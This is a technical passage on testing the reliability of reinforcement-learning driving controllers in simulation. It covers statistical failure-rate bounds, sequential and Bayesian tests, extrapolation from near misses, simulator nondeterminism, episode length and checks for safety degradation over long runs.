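When a developer tests many controllers and chooses the one with the best record, that record can understate its failure rate. Suppose a developer tests 50 controllers for 3.0 million km each, and all of them fail on average once per million kilometres. Two or three will probably finish without a failure by luck. The developer can use those runs to choose a controller but needs fresh runs to measure its failure rate.

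### Runs that are not independent

The formulas assume that runs fail independently, but failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of mistakes, inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there, and one failure can corrupt the software's internal state. Their model uses the probability that a run fails and the probability, Λ, that a run fails if the previous one did.

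In this model a cluster of failures lasts 1/(1 − Λ) runs on average. There are fewer clusters than failures, so a clean record is more likely to occur by luck than if failures were independent. When failures are rare, M clean runs give about as much evidence as M(1 − Λ) independent ones. If half of all failures are followed immediately by another, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/M to 6/M.

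Simulations can also lose independence by repeating the same drives, as the unmodified cruise-control example does. If 10,000 deterministic episodes use only 100 seeds, a clean record gives an upper bound of about 3%, not 0.03%. If the seed fixes the traffic but the ego vehicle's starting speed varies, the drives differ but tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of runs as

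N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the total, m is the number of drives that share the same traffic, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20,000 drives, twenty to each traffic pattern and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about 4,200. But a tester who has seen no failures has no data from which to estimate ρ.

Simulators that put many copies of the controller into one world make this worse. Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 worlds with twenty copies in each and sees no collision. Treating these as 20,000 independent drives gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the collision rate per drive. But if one dangerous situation would make all twenty copies crash together, the test had only 1,000 chances to find it, and the bound is 0.3%. It is safer to count each world as one run and a pile-up as one failure. The copies also form each other's traffic, which may be more orderly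 than traffic on a real road.

### Conditions and controllers that change

A failure rate applies only to the conditions in which the tester measured it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore require test cases that are statistically representative of actual use. For example, a controller might fail 0.1 times per million kilometres in ordinary weather and 10 times per million kilometres in heavy rain. If heavy rain makes up 1% of the test distance but 10% of the distance in service, the failure rate will be about 0.2 per million kilometres in the test and 1.1 in service. The tester can correct for this by measuring the rate in each condition and weighting the rates by their share of real driving, as long as the test covers enough distance in each condition. Importance sampling applies the same kind of weighting to individual runs.

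The failure rate may also change during a drive. Butler and Finelli note that the tester then has to estimate a separate rate for each stage of operation, which takes even more testing.

The controller must also stay the same. Developers of conventional software can often repair one faulty line, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour everywhere, including in situations it used to handle well. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix can do unlimited damage and that only a long failure-free period afterwards restores confidence. Fixing faults one at a time also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and at the 130th it was 70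 times.

### Deciding when to stop

The distances in the table assume that the tester fixes the plan before starting. Suppose the tester instead stops at 3.0 million km if there have been no failures, otherwise continues to 4.7 million km and allows one failure, and then to 6.3 million km and allows two. A controller that fails exactly once per million kilometres would then pass 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. With no limit on the number of extensions, it would be certain to pass eventually.

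Restarting the count after each failure is worse, because each new attempt gives the same controller another 5% chance of driving 3.0 million km without a failure. With ten attempts, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

A sequential test lets the tester look at the result continuously without this error. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester picks two rates in advance, one unacceptable (λ₁) and one that a good controller should achieve (λ₀), and keeps track of how much better the good rate explains the results:

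ratio = (λ₀/λ₁)ᵏ × e^((λ₁ − λ₀)d)

The ratio rises with every kilometre driven and drops with every failure. If the true failure rate is λ₁ or higher, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks.

With λ₁ at one failure per million kilometres and λ₀ at 0.2, the controller passes at 3.7 million km with no failures, 5.8 million with one, or 7.8 million with two. Each further failure adds 2.0 million km. These distances are about a quarter longer than those of the fixed tests because the tester can stop at any point. The tester can also stop and reject the controller, for example when the ratio falls to 0.1. Two failures in the first 1.1 million km would then end the test, and a controller that truly achieves λ₀ would have at most a 10% chance of being rejected.

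The sequential test still needs independent failures, representative conditions and an unchanged controller.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Testing for a rate of one failure per million kilometres is expensive but possible. The required distance is inversely proportional to the target failure rate, so testing soon becomes impractical for life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli consider a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The mean time to failure is then 10¹⁰ hours, so 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

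Littlewood and Strigini make the same point in terms of belief. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing should put the chance of surviving a further time t at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ this probability is one half. A million failure-free kilometres therefore support only an even chance that the next million will also be failure-free. To conclude that a system will probably run for 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer has to watch it do so for 10⁹ hours or start with strong reasons to trust it.

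Kalra and Paddock apply this reasoning to cars. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate for human drivers in 2013, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. To have an 80% chance of showing that the death rate is 20% below the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Reported crashes of any severity are far more common than deaths, so the equivalent test for them requires only 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about a month of driving.

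All three arguments assume a constant failure rate and use only the failure record. Testing parts separately could improve on them, but only if the parts fail independently. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 drives and an emergency brake misses one dangerous mistake in 1,000. If these failures are independent, multiplying gives one crash in a million drives, but the same fog might blind both. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

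Fast simulation weakens one part of the argument, Butler and Finelli's expectation that tests of real-time software would run no faster than the software does in service, and often slower. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The simulated miles far exceed the 275 million the test requires. But a simulated test without failures bounds the failure rate in the simulator, and a statistical formula cannot show how closely that matches the rate on the road.

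### Adding evidence from before the test

Zhao and colleagues argue that the calculation should include what engineers already know about a car before it goes on the road, without making them claim more than they can justify. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, engineers have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. When failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on those choices, including ones made only for mathematical convenience.

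Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less information. The engineer states two things: a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, and the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

With no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. All of the engineer's confidence θ sits exactly at the goal, and the remaining doubt sits just above the target rate λ, where an unacceptable controller has the best chance of a clean record. After a distance d without failure, the confidence that the controller meets the target is

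θe^(−εd) / [θe^(−εd) + (1 − θ)e^(−λd)]

If the target is one failure per million kilometres and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower, an engineer who starts out 90% confident that the controller meets the goal needs 0.75 million km of driving to become 95% confident that it meets the target. An engineer who starts at 50% needs 3.0 million km, about the same as in the classical test, and one who starts at 10% needs 5.2 million. For the fatality rate in Kalra and Paddock's example, Zhao and colleagues obtain 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation.

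The reduction in test driving comes entirely from the prior. An engineer who starts with 95% confidence needs no test driving, so most of the argument is about whether that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that brings the car to a stop. These subsystems need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A neural network that drives without such a monitor gives engineers much less basis for confidence.

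A failure during the test also greatly increases the distance required. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one death raises the required distance to 3.9 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a conventional uniform prior. After a death, the most pessimistic prior places the 90% probability on the car being nearly perfect. A nearly perfect car would almost never have produced the death, so the death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

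When developers retrain a controller, engineers can use the same method to apply evidence from the old version to the new one. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles. If engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further driving. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because engineers have no direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, only a fairly strong belief that it is at least as safe as the old one.

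This analysis still treats miles as independent. When Salako and Zhao allowed for doubt about independence, they found that a failure-free record can give less confidence than a record with a few failures. A likely reason is that a failure-free record also fits a system whose failures arrive in rare, long bursts, and isolated failures are evidence against such a pattern. They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, more failure-free miles eventually lower that confidence.

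### Extrapolating from near misses

The methods so far use only the number of failures, not how close the other drives came to failing. With extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods, testers can use the most dangerous moments of ordinary driving to estimate how often something worse would happen.

The tester divides the driving into equal blocks, for instance of 100 km, and records the smallest time to collision in each. Let z be that value with its sign reversed, so that a higher z is more dangerous and z = 0 is contact. If the blocks are long enough and the driving is similar throughout, the values approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

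P(block value ≤ z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ is the typical level, σ the spread, and ξ the shape of the tail, with ξ = 0 as a limiting case. The tester fits these three parameters to the recorded blocks and calculates the probability that a block goes past zero.

The safety margin can replace time to collision, but its value at contact varies with the ego vehicle's speed. Under the linear rule, it is −45 m at 25 m/s and −24 m at 10 m/s. A measure with the same value at every collision is easier to extrapolate.

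The result depends heavily on the shape of the tail. Suppose the typical smallest time to collision per 100 km is 4 s (μ = −4) and the spread is 0.5 s.

| Shape ξ | Estimated collisions per million km |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 3.4 |
| +0.1 | 28 |

If the shape parameter is below −0.125, the model gives a collision zero probability. With 200 blocks, or 20,000 km, sampling error alone can shift the estimated shape by about 0.1 in either direction, so an extreme value estimate is nearly useless without a confidence interval.

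The best support for the method from real driving is *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, by Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017). They applied the method to a field test of 250,000 km and found its estimates reasonable compared with an estimate of rear-end collisions from crash statistics. A test of that length with no failures could only have shown a failure rate below 12 per million kilometres. However, the vehicles were in ordinary road use, and agreement for rear-end collisions does not establish that the method works for other types of crash or for learned controllers.

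The results also depend on the choice of threat measure. *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung and colleagues, 2016) found that measuring closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave more robust results than measuring closeness to the collision itself. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, a 2026 study of Volvo field data, uses a related measure called the brake threat number, which compares the braking a situation requires with the braking available.

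Other researchers have estimated risk across road networks rather than for individual vehicles. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues that used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate short-term crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These estimates don't measure the reliability of any one controller.

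Extrapolating from near misses to collisions fails when the two have different causes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the assumption that the process behaves smoothly enough to predict unobserved levels. Littlewood and Strigini had warned long before that software breaks this kind of assumption, because a small change in input can produce a completely different output. A controller might keep a comfortable gap for a million kilometres and then accelerate into a stationary lorry that its network misidentifies, even though none of its earlier near misses pointed to such a crash.

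The cruise-control agent has a break of this kind at the safe distance, where its reference speed switches. Near misses in which the gap stays above that distance may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent behaves closer to contact. An emergency brake that overrides the controller creates a similar break.

In simulation, a tester can check the method on an earlier, less reliable version of the controller, which will crash often enough for the tester to count the crashes. The tester can use only the collision-free blocks to predict the number of crashes, then compare the prediction with the actual count. A close match would support using the method on the final version, although that version may no longer have the common failures, only the sudden ones.

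## Setting up long and repeated runs in simulation

Once testers know how much driving the target requires, they must decide how to divide it. A thousand hours can be split into 60,000 one-minute episodes or run continuously for almost six weeks, and the two expose different faults.

### The procedure from frozen controller to replayed failure

The tester first freezes the controller, which sometimes takes more than saving the network's weights. Some training programs rescale observations using running averages, and if these averages keep updating during the test, the controller keeps changing. Many programs also add random noise to the actions so that the controller tries alternatives, and the tester has to switch this noise off. If the policy assigns a probability to each action, the tester also decides whether the controller takes the most probable action or draws one at random according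 to those probabilities.

Next, the tester fixes the road, speed range, tyre grip, sensor noise, and the simulator's version and time step. For the cruise-control agent, the driving conditions might include a dry, straight road and a lead vehicle travelling at 15 to 30 m/s.

The starting states and traffic need more variety than in the original example. The tester can draw the starting speeds of both vehicles and the gap between them at random, keeping the gap at or above the safe distance. The tester can also replace the lead vehicle's sine-wave motion with a target speed that changes every 5 to 60 seconds. Runs should last much longer than the 60-second training episodes, for example an hour.

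The tester writes the list of seeds before the first run. Using separate seeds for the starting state, the traffic and the sensor noise lets the tester vary one while keeping the others fixed. If the simulation program itself crashes, the tester should find out why before trying another seed, because the controller's actions may have caused the crash.

The stopping rule determines what happens after a collision. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses the GPUDrive simulator, where a vehicle that collides can stop where it is, disappear or carry on. Stopping is closest to reality. Disappearing removes the hazard from the road, while carrying on lets one vehicle have several collisions. For a single ego vehicle, the simplest rule is to end the run. A safe-distance violation should not end it, because the tester wants to see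 whether the controller restores the gap.

A minimal log has two entries for each run and seven for each time step:

| Entry | Recorded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller version | once per run | checksum of the saved weights |
| Seeds | once per run | start 17, traffic 4021, noise 88 |
| Time since reset | every step | 1,284.3 s |
| Gap | every step | 43.2 m |
| Ego speed | every step | 25.0 m/s |
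| Lead speed | every step | 24.0 m/s |
| Safety margin | every step | −1.8 m |
| Command | every step | −0.6 m/s² |
| Latency | every step | 12 ms |

Latency is the time between an observation and the resulting command. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which studies a mobile robot and lifts, gives variation in a neural network's computing time as one reason identical tests can end differently. At 25 m/s, a car with an extra 100 ms of latency travels another 2.5 m before the command takes effect.

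The tester should also record how much traffic was present. By default, CARLA does not log how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually places on the map (*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, 2025), so a good result on half-empty streets could be mistaken for a good result in traffic. An hour of the log above takes up about 2 MB, so storage space should not stop the tester from keeping successful runs as well as failed ones.

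The tester replays each failure about ten times with the same controller, seeds and starting state. A failure that doesn't recur still counts, because one with a 10% chance of recurring in each replay has a 35% chance of not recurring in any of the ten. The tester can exclude a failure if the log shows that the simulator caused it, but should then look for the same fault in runs that passed. For example, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) describes a CARLA scenario in which a software bug let the ego vehicle drive through a street barrier.

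### Short episodes, one continuous run or several

Suppose the tester has 100 hours of simulated driving. The table gives the chance that each design produces at least one crash, for five hypothetical faults.

| Fault | 6,000 one-minute episodes | One 100-hour run | Fifty two-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One starting state in 1,000 leads to a crash | 99.8% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| One crash per 100 hours, at any time | 63% | 63% | 63% |
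| No crash for 30 minutes, then one per hour | 0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Early traffic leads one run in ten to crash in its second hour | 0% | 10% | 99.5% |
| No crash for ten hours, then one per hour | 0% | over 99.9% | 0% |

Short episodes are best for finding bad starting states. A single continuous run can expose faults that take many hours to appear, but it covers only one starting state and one history. Repeated continuous runs expose faults that depend on what happened earlier, if each run is long enough. The tester can combine all three, for example with 3,000 one-minute episodes, fifteen two-hour runs and one twenty-hour run. This also takes 100 hours and has at least a 63% chance of exposing each of the five faults.

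The continuous runs have to be longer than the training episodes because the controller can eventually reach situations it never encountered in training. If the cruise-control agent settles 0.1 m/s below its reference speed, it loses almost no reward, but the integral of the velocity error, one of its three observations, grows by 6 m in a 60-second episode and by 360 m in an hour. The network then has to respond to a value far outside its usual training range.

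A reset clears the integral and any other memory in the controller, such as the state of a filter that smooths sensor readings. It also replaces the gap and speeds reached during the drive with a new starting state. Frequent resets also give too much weight to the start of a drive. If the vehicle takes ten seconds to settle behind the lead vehicle, settling makes up a sixth of a one-minute test but only 0.3% of a one-hour test.

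In *SAINT-ACC*, Das and Won (2021) evaluated a reinforcement-learning cruise control in more than 12,000 simulation runs with different amounts of traffic, which covers traffic conditions well. But they trained it in seven-minute episodes, so testing it well beyond the length of its training episodes would require much longer runs.

Testers can collect many samples of driving late in a run by saving the state of several long runs after, say, 30 minutes and starting short episodes from those states. This works only if the saved state includes the integral and everything else that the controller or the simulator carries forward.

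### Seeds, starting states and trained copies

Repeating a run with a new simulation seed shows how much the result depends on chance events in the traffic. Changing the starting state shows how the result depends on the initial gap and speeds. Retraining the controller with a new training seed produces a different network, even with the same code and reward, because the initial weights and training experience differ.

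To find out whether a particular controller is safe, a tester should test that controller. Training several controllers with the same method, as Wang and colleagues did with ten per method, helps show whether the method reliably produces safe ones.

Suppose the tester uses T trained copies, the same S starting states for every copy, and E seeds for each combination of the two. If the three effects simply add up, the variance of the average result is

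σ_T²/T + σ_S²/S + σ_E²/(TSE)

where σ_T is the standard deviation between copies, σ_S between starting states and σ_E between seeds. For the average of one particular copy, the first term drops out and T is 1 in the last.

For example, the tester can do at most 1,000 one-hour runs. The controllers average two safe-distance violations per hour, with standard deviations of 0.5 between copies, 0.8 between starting states and 1.5 between seeds. The table gives the standard error in violations per hour.

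| Division of 1,000 runs | Error for one copy | Error for the training method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 10 starting states, 100 seeds | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 1 copy, 1,000 starting states, 1 seed | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10 copies, 10 starting states, 10 seeds | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 10 copies, 100 starting states, 1 seed | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Running 100 seeds from each of ten starting states wastes most of the runs, because the result still depends on which ten states the tester chose. Using a new starting state for every run cuts the error for one trained controller by a factor of five. But it hardly improves the result for the training method, because the tester has still tested only one controller trained that way.

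In practice, the tester does not know the three standard deviations in advance and often wants to answer both questions. They might use 600 runs to test the controller intended for use, each from a different starting state, and 270 to test nine other copies from 30 starting states each. The remaining 130 could repeat thirteen of the starting states with ten new seeds each, to measure how much the seed affects the results. Training the nine extra copies of the cruise-control agent would add up to 75 hours of simulated driving.

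### Simulators that give different results for identical inputs

The procedure assumes that the same seed, starting state and controller always produce the same drive, which many simulators do not guarantee. CARLA and other simulators depend on game engines. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains that these engines run many calculations in parallel, which can finish in a different order each time. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Some engines also base the length of the next time step on how long the computer took to process the last frame, so the drive changes with how busy the computer is.

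Chance and colleagues repeated each of six junction scenarios in CARLA 1,000 times, using scripted vehicles and pedestrians and a fixed time step. They accepted deviations of up to 1 cm from the average path. The largest deviation, 59 cm, occurred after a car hit a pedestrian. Without a collision, vehicles deviated by at most 7 cm. Deviations stayed within 1 cm in all scenarios when the researchers kept the computer's load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, which is another reason to end a run when a collision occurs.

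In early trials, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly and three were off by about 10 cm or more. At that rate, a set of 100 repeats would have a 74% chance of containing no faults.

Software testers call a test flaky if it can pass or fail without any change to the test or the system. In their 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with an unchanged driving system and found 31.3% flaky. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin then tested a newer version of CARLA with 220 Bench2Drive scenarios, and *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that 96 (43.6%) were flaky. In one flaky scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes cut in ahead of the ego vehicle and caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind it and caused a lighter one.

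These percentages overstate how often a scenario switches between a clean drive and a crash, because the researchers called a scenario flaky if the number of infractions of any type, including driving too slowly, changed. Still, collisions with other vehicles were among the least consistent results. The driving system in both CARLA studies was not trained by reinforcement learning, but in the newer study nearly all the differences began during the simulator's initialisation, before the driving system could have caused them.

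MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was far more consistent. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. That is good enough for most purposes, but it is of the same order as the failure rates a tester may be trying to measure.

Flakiness does not necessarily bias an estimated failure rate, since it acts like one more random influence on each run. But it makes failures hard to replay and weakens comparisons that rely on two controllers facing the same traffic. It can also mislead programs that search for dangerous scenarios, a problem that Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examine in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*.

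Discarding flaky tests could badly distort a reliability test, because the scenarios most likely to change outcome are those in which the vehicle only just avoids a crash, and the tester most needs to keep these. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its test cases that were flaky, which was reasonable for building a dataset. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead combines the results of several simulators and treats a result as more trustworthy if they agree, although simulators that share a flaw can agree on a wrong result.

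Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main test. This would quickly reveal flakiness as common as CARLA's, but if only 3 scenarios in 1,000 are flaky, a sample of 30 has about a 9% chance of including one.

### Time steps and traffic

A repeatable simulation can still be inaccurate. Some simple simulators move a vehicle at its old speed for a whole time step and only then update the speed, so a braking vehicle travels too far. When it brakes from 25 m/s, its stopping distance is 1.25 m too long with 0.1-second steps and 12.5 m too long with one-second steps.

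Coarse steps can also miss brief contact. If two vehicles overlap by a centimetre while the ego vehicle brakes 3 m/s² harder than the lead vehicle, they touch for 0.16 seconds. A simulator that checks for collisions every half second would miss the contact about two times in three.

The tester can check for both problems by rerunning a sample of the runs with half the simulator's time step. The interval between the controller's decisions should stay the same, because it is part of the controller. Das and Won's cruise control, for example, picks a new target gap once a second, whatever the simulator's time step.

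Simulated traffic causes different errors. In the simplest simulations, the other vehicles repeat recorded movements and do not react to the ego vehicle. Suppose a recorded car was following 25 m behind a human driver, and the ego vehicle takes the human's place but drives 2 m/s more slowly. The recorded car will hit it from behind after 12.5 seconds, although a real driver would have braked. Recorded traffic can also hide failures, because the other drivers had already made room for the human. A lead vehicle that ignores the car behind it is fairly realistic for testing the cruise-control agent, but simulations of merging and junctions need traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle.

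Models that learn to imitate recorded traffic are only a partial solution. *TerraZero*, by Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), reports that most of these models either do not react to the ego vehicle or react less well as a simulation goes on. They work for a company that develops a competing method, but the problem they describe would affect long runs most.

Another option is to let copies of the tested controller drive the other vehicles. The copies do react, but they share the controller's habits. If every copy relies on the car on the left giving way, the copies never collide with one another, but the controller crashes when a human driver does not give way. The same concern applies to Gigaflow, a driving system trained this way and evaluated over much longer distances.

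For training, Wu and colleagues add parked cars, construction zones, jaywalking pedestrians and vehicles that follow fixed rules, and vary the vehicles' size and handling from episode to episode. A tester can likewise vary the traffic by running the frozen controller among copies of itself, rule-based vehicles and controllers from other training runs. If it crashes much less often among its own copies than in other traffic, the results from running it among copies are too optimistic.

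### Ten thousand nine-second drives

Cornelisse and colleagues' study is a good example of what a large test with short episodes can establish. They trained a policy on scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic data by self-play, with copies of the policy controlling up to 64 vehicles at once. They then tested it on 10,000 unseen scenarios. Each vehicle had nine seconds to reach the point its human driver had reached in the recording, without colliding or leaving the road.

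On average, 99.81% of the vehicles in a scenario reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The paper also reports how much the collision rate varied between scenarios, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. This error is for one trained policy and does not include variation between training runs.

The result looks less impressive when counted by scenario rather than by vehicle. In about 9% of scenarios, at least one vehicle failed or did not reach its goal (the paper gives 896 scenarios in one place and 862 in another). The averages also include vehicles that start next to their goals and hardly have to move. On the training scenarios, excluding them raised the collision rate from 0.38% to 0.5% and the off-road rate from 0.26% to 0.6%.

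A collision rate of 0.44% per nine seconds is one collision per 34 minutes of driving, close to the paper's estimate of one crash every 30 minutes. At a constant rate, a vehicle would have a 17% chance of driving for an hour without a collision. But the study cannot show whether the rate stays constant, because no drive lasts longer than nine seconds and vehicles disappear once they reach their goals.

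Many of the remaining failures happened in places that were rare in the training data, such as roundabouts, tight corners and car parks. Others happened at busy junctions and on fast roads, where vehicles have to make room for one another. The time limit also contributed to some failures, because vehicles with distant goals tried to squeeze past others to arrive in time. They might not do this on a longer drive.

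The researchers also tested the policy on an unfamiliar task, in which 27 vehicles across 13 scenarios had to reach goals behind them. The share that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%. After 15 minutes of further training on those scenarios, all the vehicles succeeded, but this does not show that they had learned to turn round in general, because they were tested on the same scenarios they had trained on.

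The scenarios contained no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and copies of the policy drove all the other moving vehicles. Within those limits, 10,000 scenarios are enough to measure the policy's short-term failure rate precisely and to find the situations it handles badly.

### Long routes and multiplied scores

In long-route benchmarks, a vehicle must handle many events in succession without a reset, so one that leaves a junction in the wrong lane has to approach the next junction from that lane. CARLA Longest6 has 36 routes through dense traffic, averaging about 1.5 km, whereas Bench2Drive routes are about 150 m long with one dangerous event each. At an average of 5 m/s, 1.5 km takes only five minutes, so Longest6 tests varied driving rather than endurance.

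Longest6 uses the driving score from the CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A collision with another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6, so two collisions on a completed route reduce the score from 100 to 36.

This makes the score depend on the length of the route. Suppose a controller hits another vehicle once every 2 km on average, at random, and always completes the route. With λ collisions per kilometre and a penalty factor p, its average score over L kilometres is

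100 × e^(−λ(1 − p)L)

A controller that drives equally badly on every route would score 97 on a route of 150 m, 74 on 1.5 km and 14 on 10 km. Cutting the 10 km route into ten equal parts and averaging their scores would raise the result from 14 to 82. Researchers cut up routes to save time. For their 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues divided CARLA routes that took around 30 minutes to run into pieces of about five minutes.

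On a long route, a controller can improve its score by stopping early. If the controller in the example stops after 5 km of the 10 km route, its average score rises from 14 to 18 because it has fewer collisions. Reporting infractions per kilometre together with the share of the route completed avoids this problem and allows comparisons between routes of different lengths.

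## Checking whether safety worsens over a run

A long run contains more failures than a short one even if the controller drives equally well throughout, so a high failure count does not prove that safety worsened. The tester has to compare late driving with early driving under the same conditions, then find out what changed. Because the controller's weights are frozen, the cause must be in the values that build up in its inputs or memory, the vehicle, the surroundings, or the software that runs the controller.

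Little direct evidence shows whether learned driving controllers become less safe over a run. Studies of long continuous operation mostly concern image-recognition software and servers. The main studies of learned controllers under changing conditions compare separate tests rather than follow one drive from start to finish.

### Values that accumulate in the controller

In the cruise-control agent, the value to watch is the integral of the velocity error, on which MathWorks sets no upper or lower limit. For example, a steady error of 0.2 m/s would bring the integral to 12 m after 60 seconds and 720 m after an hour.

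In MathWorks' demonstration, the agent starts 10 m/s below its reference speed and takes about 8 seconds to reach it, which adds roughly 40 m to the integral. Poor driving early in training may have produced larger values, but seldom with such a small error. After an hour, the network therefore receives a combination of inputs that was rare in training. The steady error can persist only while the integral has no effect on the network's output, and that may change at values that did not occur in training.

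The integral also recovers slowly. If the gap falls below the safe distance while the lead vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, the velocity error becomes −4.8 m/s. The integral then takes 150 seconds to return from 720 m to zero, and the agent may brake too weakly in the meantime. This problem, called integral windup, also occurs in conventional controllers, where engineers usually prevent it by capping the integral. Adding a cap here would change the system under test, so earlier runs would still count only if the integral had stayed below the cap.

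A tester can look for this fault without driving. They give the frozen network a fixed speed and velocity error, raise the integral from 0 to 1,000 m in small steps, and record the acceleration command at each step. If the command at an error of −4.8 m/s changes from braking to accelerating as the integral grows, the agent has a dangerous fault. A long run is still needed to establish whether the integral would reach those values in a real drive.

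Controllers with recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next, are harder to check this way. Their memory consists of numbers without a physical meaning, so the tester cannot easily tell which values are plausible. The tester can instead record the range of these values during training episodes and check whether they leave it during a long run.

### Changes in the vehicle

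A frozen controller keeps giving the same commands even as the vehicle's response changes. If hot brakes reduce the maximum deceleration from 3 to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 25 m/s grows from 104 to 125 m. Brakes recover as they cool but worn tyres do not, so pausing the test can help to separate the two effects. In an electric vehicle, motor braking also varies with the battery's charge and temperature.

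Sensor drift is harder to notice because it can affect the test record as well as the controller. If a radar drifts until it reports gaps as 2 m longer than they are, the logged safety margin will also be 2 m too large, and the log will look as good as before. The tester needs an independent measurement of the gap, which in simulation means logging the true gap alongside the sensor's reading.

The best data on the effect of load come from a simulated truck. In *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023) tested a learned cruise controller at six weights from 5 to 10 tons and compared it with a conventional feedback controller. The learned controller's average gap to the vehicle ahead rose from 67 m at 5 tons to 77 m at 10 tons, while the conventional controller's gap stayed between 94 and 96 m. By this measure, the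 heavier load did not make the learned controller less safe.

The study is weak evidence about degradation, though. The controller observed the truck's mass and had trained with varying masses, so the test included no unexpected loads. A safety filter also corrected its torque commands whenever they would have brought the truck too close. In addition, an average gap does not show the closest approach. To test an unnoticed load change, the tester could keep the observed mass at 5 tons while raising the true mass to 10. The filter also uses the observed mass, so its calculation would be wrong too.

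### Changes in the surroundings

Changes in traffic, weather and light during a long drive can look like degradation in the controller. Suppose a controller commits one safe-distance violation per hour in light traffic and four in dense traffic. If dense traffic makes up 20% of the first five hours and 80% of the next five, the violation rate rises from 1.6 to 3.4 per hour, even though the controller drives as well as it did at the start. The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing early and late hours at the same traffic density.

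The effect of changing traffic on a learned controller is less clear than one might expect. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) tested agents on four simulated driving tasks with four levels of variation in traffic density and in how nearby vehicles interact. The table gives the collision rates of agents with no added safety mechanism.

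| Task | Stationary | Mild | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 10.0% | 12.3% | 19.9% | 2.5% |
| Motorway | 5.0% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Junction | 8.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Racetrack | 7.0% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 18.7% |

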